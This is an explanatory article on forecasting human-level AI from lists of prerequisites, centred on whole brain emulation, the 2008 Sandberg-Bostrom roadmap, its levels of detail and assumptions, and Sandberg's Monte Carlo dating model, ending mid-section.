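# Forecasting human-level AI from a list of prerequisites: brain emulation, reverse-engineering the brain, and their critics

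## Forecasting from a list of prerequisites, and the routes that use the brain

Human-level AI is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. People were guessing when it would arrive before the field had a name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his conversational test of intelligence about 30% of the time. Most such guesses rest on somebody's judgement or on a trend line. In a bottom-up forecast, the forecaster lists what science and engineering must first achieve, estimates when each item will arrive, and combines the estimates into a date for human-level AI. A structured list of this kind, with or without dates, is called a roadmap.

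The human brain is the most common subject of these lists because it already does what the machine is supposed to do. Scientists can scan it, measure it and model parts of it, so a forecaster can list specific prerequisites.

Forecasters define human-level AI differently, which affects the dates they give. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a set of short interviews on when computers will be as capable as the brain, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to ask about machines as intelligent "and as conscious" as humans, and answered well over 100 years. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about technology and partly because they were answering different questions.

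### Surveys, trends and lists

The easiest way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive is to ask people who work on it. In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed the surveys then available. In one, participants at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence gave the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Excluding five people who thought it might never come, the medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. These dates span more than a century, even though enthusiasts were over-represented. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. Surveys also give outsiders little to check. Respondents need not explain what has to happen before the year they name, so nobody knows how to revise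 the answer when a particular technology runs late.

Extrapolating a trend requires no account of causes either, but the method has a better record. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) cited a 2012 review of past technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis typically beat expert judgement and every other method. Computer chess is the standard example. MIRI recounts that 43 participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would defeat the human world champion. One picked the right year, 1997, and 28 picked later years, while Kurzweil was almost exactly right by extrapolating past progress. But chess programs had improved steadily for two decades, and everybody agreed on what counted as winning. To forecast human-level AI this way, a forecaster would need a measure of general intelligence that rises predictably and a level of it that reliably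 signals human-level AI. Muehlhauser knew of no such measure in 2013.

People have often based forecasts on the trend in computing power, because the brain seems to provide a target. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the cortex performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber told the magazine that computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the hundredfold width of Bostrom's range amounts to only ten years, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is. The comparison dates only the arrival of a sufficiently fast machine, which would still need the right program to do anything intelligent.

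In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions by method, separating causal models from extrapolated trends and expert judgement. In a causal model, the outcome follows from stated facts, and different facts would give a different outcome. A bottom-up forecast built from a dated list of prerequisites fits that description. Armstrong and colleagues judged models superior to expert opinion and noted that critics can test a causal model by examining its assumptions. They also classed the claim that AI can be built by scanning a brain and simulating the scan as a plan, meaning a prediction that something will work if somebody carries it out. A plan has no date, so the forecaster must estimate when each step will become possible, using specialists' opinions, trends in microscopy or computing, or the forecaster's own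 judgement.

So the list has the same weaknesses as the other methods, but it breaks the forecast into smaller questions in the hope that the evidence for those is better. That hope has some basis for brain emulation, since much of the work looks like scaling up existing microscopes and computers, which may be easier to predict than a conceptual discovery. MIRI raised this possibility but qualified it heavily, because in 2013 nobody had emulated even a worm, and the remaining neuroscience was probably less predictable than the hardware.

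### The last prerequisite and the first route

Two rules turn a list into a date. Suppose a route to human-level AI needs *n* things, all of them, arriving in years *t*₁ to *tₙ*. The route is complete when the last of them arrives:

*R* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *tₙ*)

The item that arrives last is the bottleneck. Now suppose there are *k* routes, any one of which would do. Human-level AI arrives when the first route is complete:

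*T* = min(*R*₁, *R*₂, …, *Rₖ*)

In an invented example, a route to human-level AI needs a computer (available in 2035), a scanner (2040) and a theory of how neurons behave (2060). The route is complete in 2060, even if better funding delivers the computer in 2030. If a rival route is complete in 2050, human-level AI arrives that year, and the theory of neurons no longer affects the date.

Under these rules, a forecaster who forgets a prerequisite will tend to predict human-level AI too early, because an added prerequisite can delay a route but never speed it up. Forgetting a route will tend to make the prediction too late, because an added route can bring human-level AI forward but never delay it.

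In real lists, some items can't start until others are finished, so forecasters have to add those durations before taking the maximum. The estimates are also ranges rather than single years, so combining them requires working with probabilities. With any list, the questions are still whether every item is needed and whether anything is missing.

### Necessary and sufficient are different claims

A route is necessary if human-level AI cannot be reached without it, so *T* cannot come before *R*. A route is sufficient if completing it would produce human-level AI, so *T* cannot come after *R*.

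People who write about the brain and AI often confuse the claim that understanding the brain is necessary for AI with the claim that it is sufficient. Either can be true while the other is false. Studying brains may be the only way to find the methods of intelligence, but understanding them would not be enough if they required computers that nobody can build. Or a finished theory might let programmers write the brain's methods straight into software, but that theory would not be necessary if engineers had already built AI by trial and error twenty years earlier.

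The distinction between necessary and sufficient prerequisites determines what an argument about the brain can prove about AI. A neuroscientist who shows that the brain will remain a mystery for a century has shown that AI is far off only if there is no other way to build it. An enthusiast who shows that a brain-mapping project is on schedule must still show that the finished map would yield an intelligent machine. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum to expect computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if brain emulation succeeds, and in two to four centuries if it does not. He treats emulation as sufficient and much faster than the alternatives, but not necessary.

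### The minimum of neuroscience

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. In mammals the usual signal is the spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. A synapse is the junction at which one neuron affects another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use. This capacity for change is called plasticity, and neuroscientists regard it as the basis of learning. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one that shows individual synapses, researchers preserve a dead brain, image it (usually in very thin slices) and trace the cells through the images. The resulting map records the wiring at one moment but does not record spikes.

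The animals in the table recur throughout the literature on copying brains. The figures for the first three come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), and the ratios are rounded.

| Adult animal | Neurons | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | |
| Fruit fly (brain) | about 130,000 to 140,000 | about 450 times |
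| Mouse (brain) | about 63 to 70 million | about 500 times |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion (disputed) | about 1,300 times |

The worm is an odd model for other nervous systems because only a few of its neurons seem to spike. Others, including its motor neurons, appear to use signals that vary smoothly in strength.

The human figure is based on very few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men, whose data support an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gave 61 to 73 billion, and the difference has no settled explanation. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual number against these criticisms. The disagreement matters little for forecasting. If the computing a brain model needs grows in proportion to its neurons, going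 from 61 to 99 billion changes the forecast by about one year at Schmidhuber's rate of falling costs. How much detail each neuron needs is a far bigger uncertainty.

The brain also contains glial cells, which do not fire spikes but can influence the signals between neurons. Lent estimates that there are about as many glial cells as neurons. The figure of ten glial cells per neuron, which still appears in papers, is out of date.

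### Three routes

The physicist Daniel Eth compared three main routes to human-level AI in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and asked what each would require. He was mainly concerned with which route would be safest, and he put no dates on the requirements, so the paper is a roadmap rather than a forecast.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain, turning the scan into a computer model and running it. The model has to reproduce the brain's internal cause-and-effect dynamics closely enough to behave as the brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which most later work starts, distinguishes this from simulation, which need only match outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues follow this distinction and give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's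 style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer, because the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would have the memory, or would lack it for the same reasons as the writer.

Anyone emulating a brain must also choose a level of emulation, which is how much biological detail to model, from whole regions down to single molecules. Any level above the most detailed one relies on scale separation, the condition that processes below some level can be summarised without changing what the larger system does. If brains have no such level, or have one only at a very fine level of detail, the list of prerequisites grows much longer.

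Brain-inspired AI, which Eth calls neuromorphic, uses principles from the brain but leaves out the biological detail. Research towards it is called reverse-engineering the brain, and it tries to work out how the brain produces intelligence so that a machine can use the same methods without copying a particular person's brain. Engineered AI, which Eth calls "de novo", is whatever programmers can get to work, whether or not it resembles a brain. The routes are not sharply separated. For example, Eth observes that a model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between emulation and brain-inspired AI.

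In the notation used earlier, his requirements come out like this:

- Engineered AI = max(hardware, AI research)
- Brain-inspired AI = max(hardware, neuroscience)
- Whole brain emulation = max(hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale probes)

Every line includes hardware. The first leaves out neuroscience, because Eth thinks hardware and AI research together are enough to complete it. The probes are devices, not yet invented when he wrote, that would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens at a scale too fine for brain scanners such as MRI, and electron microscopes, which can resolve that scale, work only on dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom disagree and do not list the probes as a requirement for emulation.

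The last two lines both include "hardware" and "neuroscience", but Eth notes that the words mean different things in each. Emulation needs a bigger computer and more knowledge of details, whereas brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding. If the words meant the same thing in both lines, emulation could never arrive before brain-inspired AI, because it needs everything on the other list and one thing more. Given the difference, emulation can come first only if the brain's general principles are harder to find than all the details are to collect. Anyone who expects a copied brain to be the first human-level AI is assuming this, and also that engineers who don't draw on the brain will take longer than emulation.

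The items also affect one another. Faster computers speed up AI research, better AI helps to design chips, and both help neuroscientists analyse their data, so a delay or breakthrough in one area usually spreads to the others. Eth adds that most technology that advances emulation also advances brain-inspired AI. A project that sets out to copy the brain may therefore end up giving someone else the principles for building brain-inspired AI.

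There are four views on these routes. Advocates of emulation think that running a detailed enough brain scan on a powerful enough computer would produce human-level AI before anyone could explain how it thinks. Advocates of reverse-engineering expect that finding a few of the brain's principles would make a complete copy unnecessary. Sceptics reply that the brain is too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to predict how long either project would take. Others would leave the brain out, because they expect engineers to reach human-level AI with methods that borrow little from it.

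## Copying a brain without understanding it: the 2008 emulation roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. It invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Sandberg and Bostrom combined an earlier discussion paper with the participants' additions and published the result as a roadmap in 2008. It is still the fullest statement of the case for emulation, though they called it a first draft. A group hosted by Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, is preparing a revised version.

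Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a technology nobody had built would attract untestable claims. They adopted a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who wanted designers of such technologies to list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. The roadmap therefore discusses at length what might be wrong with the plan, which makes it easier to criticise than most predictions about AI.

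### A database and a set of rules

The roadmap's central hypothesis is that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts, with all the low-level information about them that affects how the brain works, and a set of local update rules, which specify how each part changes from one moment to the next. The computer starts with the state of every part, applies the rules to get the state a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeats. If the database and the rules are right, the model should behave like the brain, even if nobody can explain why.

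Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detailed knowledge (how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals) from functional understanding (why it is organised that way). Their example is the rhythms in the activity of groups of neurons, which may help the brain bind concepts together. A programmer needn't know whether they do. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those properties will reproduce the rhythms and their effects.

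Sandberg and Bostrom then concede that nobody could emulate a brain without some functional understanding of it. Researchers can't measure everything, so they need theories to decide which data are relevant. They also need to know something about higher-level brain activity to check the result. For example, they can't tell whether an emulation is in deep sleep unless they know what deep sleep looks like in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the necessary understanding to fall far short of a theory of intelligence, but it is still a prerequisite, and nobody can say in advance how much will be enough.

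### What counts as an emulation

The roadmap gives a mathematical version of the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose a brain in state *x*(*t*) receives input *I* and produces output *O*(*t*). One function gives its next state and another gives its output:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A computer model has its own state *X*(*t*) and its own functions *F* and *G*. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as *f* once each model state is paired with a brain state. This condition rules out a model whose outputs match only because somebody chose a clever *G*.

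Even a simulation of a brain probably can't meet the strict definition. A network of only three neurons can be chaotic, meaning tiny differences in starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulation that passed would behave as the original brain might have, though not necessarily as it did.

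Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, instead distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. By that standard, an emulation on an ordinary computer would seem to be just a very good simulation. This could matter to the question of whether the machine is conscious, but it doesn't affect a forecast of human-level AI, which depends on what the machine can do.

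Sandberg and Bostrom also list the achievements that would lead up to the emulation of a particular brain:

| Criterion | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
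| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | A model with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5. Individual emulation | A model that resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills |

The first three criteria do not require an emulation. Three more follow criterion 5: the emulation can fill a social role such as a job (6a), it is conscious (6b), and it is the same person as the original (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these last three aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

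Meeting criterion 4 is enough for human-level AI if the emulated brain is human. A machine with the full human range of behaviour and learning could do the intellectual work that people do, even if it had lost the scanned person's memories and had to be taught again. Such an emulation could therefore succeed as AI even if it disappointed someone who had hoped to survive death through it.

People who announce emulations don't always apply such criteria. After posts about an "uploaded" fruit fly spread online, Carboncopies denied in *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* that anyone had uploaded a fly, and called for standards to validate such claims.

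### Eleven levels of detail

The level of emulation determines how much biological detail the database must hold. The roadmap adapts its scale of levels from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level includes the detail of the one before. Level 5 includes ion channels, which are pores through which charged atoms enter and leave a cell.

| Level | What the model represents |
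|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the connections between them |
| 3. Analogue network population | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron |
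| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

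Models further down the table need less understanding but more computing power, so copying a brain without understanding it is most plausible at the levels that need the largest computers. The basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, so a level 10 model would need relatively little new theory, but it would need an impractically large computer. A level 1 model might be a small program, but its programmer would have to know what each part of the brain computes, which is the knowledge that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

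In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need the detail of levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The participants thought levels 4 to 6 would require a scanning resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and tracing them takes a resolution about ten times finer in at least two directions. A scan of a human brain at this resolution would contain more than 10^21 volume elements.

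The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants but don't report how many answered, the exact question or how confident they were. People who attend a workshop on emulating brains are probably more likely than other neuroscientists to think that a manageable level exists. None of them had emulated a brain, so they had no past successes or failures to base their answers on.

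The consensus also covers models with very different requirements. The roadmap estimates that a level 6 model needs about ten million times as much processing power as a level 4 model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that existing microscopes already had enough resolution for level 5. Beyond that level, sharper images would help little, and researchers would need a way to map the brain's chemistry. A scan at the agreed resolution might therefore be enough for a level 4 model but leave out information essential to a level 6 model. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that experts still disagreed about what emulation would require, including whether it must cover the whole body.

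### Scanning, translation and simulation

The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities, all of which an emulation needs: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

To scan a brain, researchers must first preserve it and cut it into pieces without losing the microscopic structure. They must then image the whole volume at sufficient resolution and record whatever information determines how the tissue works. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first scans to destroy the brain.

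Sandberg and Bostrom illustrated the difficulty of imaging a large volume with a 10 cubic millimetre block of brain, large enough to contain a circuit for detecting the orientation of lines. Some microscopes destroy each layer of tissue after imaging it, so researchers have to image everything in fine detail the first time. For this block, that would have taken about 2,000 years with the equipment of 2008. Another machine kept the slices on a long tape, so researchers could survey them coarsely and then return to the neurons they wanted. They would need to image perhaps a thousandth of the block in fine detail, which would cut the job to months. Whole brain emulation would gain much less from this shortcut because it needs all the neurons. For a whole human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a tenth of the tissue would need the finest imaging.

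In the translation stage, software has to correct distortions, remove noise, fill in missing data and trace each cell from slice to slice. It then has to identify the types of cell, find the synapses, work out which cells they connect and estimate how each part behaves. The results go into the database, which supplies the numbers for a mathematical model of the neurons. In 2008 people still did much of the tracing by hand, at one or two hours per cubic micrometre, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected better software to solve this problem.

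They were less sure about estimating the behaviour of neurons and synapses from images, which they called the hardest and least understood problem. Shape provides some clues. Synapses with a thick layer of material on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, and those with a thin layer seem to inhibit it. But some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor needed to pass on ordinary signals. They can become active later, yet they look the same as working synapses under the electron microscope. A model based only on the images could therefore get the signals wrong even if its wiring were correct. Carboncopies describes the conversion of brain data into working emulations as "almost non-existent".

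The third capability, simulation, needs enough memory, processing power and communication between processors to run the model. It also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot body, because people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental problems within days. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect the body or surroundings to be a major obstacle. But emulating only the brain could cause trouble, because the spinal cord also learns. An emulation attached to a generic spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months while it adapted. Scanning the original cord would add little work, since it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

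The items on this list attract funding for different reasons. Computers improve because there is a huge market for them. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses. Some items have few uses outside emulation, including automated handling of large numbers of tissue blocks and automated estimation of how neurons behave. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these the hardest to forecast because so few people worked on them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation.

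That is a problem for a forecast, because an item with little funding and few researchers may well be the bottleneck. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless concluded that computing power and money for automated scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. This is hard to reconcile with their judgement that estimating the behaviour of neurons was the least understood problem. They also wrote that extra funding could expand scanning or computing facilities fairly easily but would speed up neuroscience less.

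Which prerequisite arrives last also affects how much warning people would get. If computing power came last, researchers would emulate increasingly complex animals as computers improved. If neural modelling came last, big enough computers and good enough scanners would already exist, and researchers might go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans quite suddenly.

### The milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom split the work into two phases. In the first, researchers develop the methods and find out whether emulation is feasible. In the second, they apply those methods to larger and larger brains. The main milestones are:

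1. **Ground-truth models.** Researchers assemble test cases in which they already know the right answer, such as artificial tissue generated by software, and check their methods against them.
2. **The appropriate level.** They establish how much detail an emulation needs.
3. **Function from scans.** They show that a scan contains everything they need to know about how the tissue behaves at that level.
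4. **A complete inventory.** They record every part of a small nervous system. For the worm *C. elegans*, this would include the electrical properties of its cells and synapses as well as the wiring.
5. **An automated pipeline.** A piece of tissue goes in and a working model comes out, without much human help.
6. **A partial emulation.** They emulate one neural system, such as a retina, from a scan of that particular tissue.
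7. **A worm.**
8. **A snail or an insect, including its ability to learn.**
9. **A mouse or rat, followed by a larger mammal.**
10. **A human.**

The roadmap also includes simulations of a single cell, an animal's body and a whole organism. The organism simulation would use general data about the species, so it would not count as an emulation even if it moved convincingly.

The snail or insect would allow a much better test than a convincing wriggle, because researchers could train the animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembered the training. A model built only from general knowledge of the species wouldn't have that memory. Success with an insect still wouldn't guarantee success with a mouse because, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, the link between a neuron's shape and its behaviour may vary between species. The second phase could therefore involve new science as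 well as bigger machines.

Work on most of these technologies can begin without waiting for another to be finished. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from this that there were no obvious bottlenecks. That is true of starting the work, but a human emulation still has to wait for the last technology to be finished.

### Scale separation

The plan depends most on the assumption that the brain has scale separation, which can occur when processes differ greatly in size or speed. For instance, software can emulate a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack this property, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is at least one level below which detail can be left out, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if there is none.

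"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" suggests the synapse as one possible cut-off for the detail a model needs. About 200 chemicals take part in changing the strength of synapses, but many may do the same few basic jobs. If so, a model could replace the chemistry with a short description of its effects on signals and synaptic strength. In 2008 nobody had a firm estimate of how long that description needed to be.

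Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating one neuron changed an animal's decision as a reason for caution about scale separation. A level 4 model could reproduce that effect because it includes individual neurons. Single molecules would be a bigger problem, because synapses contain so few molecules of some kinds that one chance collision can set off a chain of reactions. A random number generator can stand in for these collisions if only their statistics matter. But if their exact pattern carries information that the brain uses, the model has to include the molecules.

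Researchers can test for scale separation by modelling the same small piece of brain at several levels and comparing each model with the real tissue. A model needs to match only the properties that matter to the brain's computations. A match would support a cut-off at that level for that piece of brain. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the cut-off might lie at the next level down, and a defender of scale separation could repeat that argument at every level down to atoms. In practice, scale separation can be tested only together with a second assumption, that people can build a computer able to run the model.

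### The other assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom name evidence that would count against some of their other assumptions. For the rest, the evidence in the table is inferred from the assumptions themselves.

| Assumption | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything about brain activity that affects behaviour | A mental ability that no computer program could reproduce |
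| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and how they interact is enough, without total understanding | Accurate parts and interactions that still don't produce brain-like activity |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to simulate them | Repeated failure to predict how isolated parts respond |
| Simulation tractability | People can build a computer big enough to run the model | Proof that only an impossibly detailed model works |
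| Brain-centredness | The model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body | Behaviour that goes wrong until the model includes the rest of the body |

The plan requires few philosophical assumptions if the goal is only to reproduce the brain's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it convenient, but not necessary, to assume that everything mental depends on the physical. In their view, only a conscious emulation requires the further assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental states.

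If an emulation failed, researchers couldn't tell why from the failure alone. The scan might have missed something, the model might have too little detail, or the brain might do something no computer can. The ground-truth cases come first so that researchers can check the scan and the translation before they conclude that the theory is wrong.

One objection to computability is that brains vary continuously while digital computers work in steps. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a computer can use arbitrarily small steps. Storing a signal with *M* bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^*M*) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit, so a modest number of bits makes rounding errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, disputes the roadmap's treatment of analogue computation and noise, but thinks attempts at emulation can inform such philosophical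 debates.

The roadmap rates thirteen biological complications by how likely an emulation is to need them and how much trouble they would cause. It rates the four that might cause profound trouble, including quantum computation, as "very unlikely" to be needed, and the others as minor or medium trouble. The estimates are informal, and some look too optimistic. For example, the roadmap treats undiscovered signalling chemicals as a minor problem, although Sandberg and Bostrom elsewhere call modelling the effects of such chemicals a sizeable challenge.

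*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* has better evidence on another possible problem, that a scan of a dead brain records its structure but not its ongoing activity. People have recovered after near-drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had temporarily stopped. An emulation might therefore lose only its most recent memories.

### What follows for human-level AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation would be easier to forecast than AI because it had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extending existing technology. In 2008 they knew of no clear measure of how far AI was from success. With emulation, a forecaster can choose a level of detail, count what must be scanned, stored and updated, and compare the totals with trends in microscopes and computers.

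This approach works well for equipment but less well for using images to estimate how neurons behave, because nobody can tell how far off an undiscovered method is. The goal is also less well defined than it looks, since nobody yet knows how detailed the emulation must be. Emulation does have an advantage over AI, but only for some of the prerequisites on the list.

If the assumptions hold and researchers develop all three capabilities for a human brain, emulation is sufficient for human-level AI. The emulation would have the full range of human behaviour and learning because it would reproduce the processes that produce them in people. Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". Early emulations might run slower than a living brain, but they could still do the same work.

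The argument gives no reason to think emulation is necessary, and Sandberg and Bostrom didn't claim it was. They thought AI might overtake emulation, then speed up neuroscience and help complete an emulation. They also thought partial success at emulation might help AI, for example if researchers found that circuits in the cortex worked as a general learning system. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide, follows Bostrom's later book and likewise presents emulation and hand-written algorithms as two possible routes.

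If emulation is sufficient, human-level AI arrives no later than the year emulation is complete (*T* ≤ *R* in the notation used earlier). But the roadmap estimates only when the computers will be ready. Emulation may be complete much later, and another route may reach human-level AI first, so the date for computers sets neither a latest nor an earliest year for *T*. To get a latest year from this argument, a forecaster also has to estimate when scanning and translation will be ready.

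## From the list to a date: models of when emulation could arrive

Sandberg and Bostrom put dates on only one of their three capabilities, the computers that would run the model. Six years later Sandberg added guesses about scanning and neuroscience and combined all three. His median date for emulation, assuming it ever arrives, was 2064.

### When the computers become affordable

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how fast the computer must be by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the calculations each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, which includes the currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron, they counted 10^15 of these parts, called compartments. Each needs about 1,000 calculations per step, with 10,000 steps per second, so the total is 10^22 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, a standard measure of computing speed).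 They then estimated when a million dollars would buy a computer that fast.

They used two trends for the price of processing. Supercomputer prices suggested that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, while prices of commodity (mass-market) computers suggested every 6.4 years. The memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. The table gives the earliest years in which emulating a human brain at normal speed would be affordable.

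| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Processing (FLOPS) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analogue network population | 50 | 2008 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^6 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
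| 7. Proteome | 10^7 | 2034 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 2038 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^9 | 2043 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

An emulation needs both memory and processing, so the later of the two dates applies. For level 6, the roadmap's date for processing is 2044 on the faster trend and 2087 on the slower one. The 2029 date that people sometimes give for level 6 is for memory alone.

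For levels 4 to 6, which the workshop favoured, the dates run from 2019 to 2087. Moving from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the commodity trend. Using the commodity trend instead of the supercomputer trend adds 23 years at level 4 and 43 at level 6. So even if both trends continued unbroken and we knew exactly how much detail an emulation needs, uncertainty about the price of computing would still leave the date uncertain by decades.

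With $1 billion, a project could afford the processing 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Meeting that date on the commodity trend would take the full $1 billion, which moves the estimate from 2068 to about 2049.

Running the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed would also bring the date forward by 7 to 13 years, because it would need a hundredth of the processing. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a computer big enough to emulate a mouse's brain should be affordable 11 to 19 years before one big enough for a person's.

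Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures debatable and claim only to have the right order of magnitude. They point out that a tenfold error moves a date by only about five years. They seem to have made one such error, because the numbers in their level 4 row multiply to 10^19 FLOPS, not the 10^18 they report. Larger errors are possible in the other direction because, as they note, the cost might fall by several orders of magnitude if brain models could run on cheap graphics chips.

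The table's weakness is that it assumes prices will keep falling at the same rate, in some rows for more than a century. It also gives single years where the evidence supports only ranges.

### Sandberg's model, step by step

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to deal with both problems. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing its inputs at random from ranges that the modeller has chosen. The spread of the answers shows what those ranges imply. Each run of Sandberg's model goes like this:

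1. Draw the level of emulation from a distribution centred around electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how much processing the emulation needs.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The model favours no order of magnitude, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computing. The program resamples historical data on computing performance and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.
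4. Find the year, if there is one, in which the budget buys enough processing.
5. Draw the year in which serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins, at some point in the next 30 years.
6. Draw the time that scanning takes, from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. If the draw is negative, drop the minus sign.
7. Draw the time that neuroscience takes, from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years.
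8. Take the latest of the three resulting dates.

If *H* is the year in which the hardware is ready, *B* the year in which research begins, and *S* and *N* the years that scanning and neuroscience take, emulation arrives in

*R* = max(*H*, *B* + *S*, *B* + *N*)

Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so a late start delays both. Sandberg defined the start as the point at which researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain, so he did not count the several brain-mapping projects already running in 2014. He thought scanning was basically engineering from then on and would take roughly a decade, about as long as the human genome effort.

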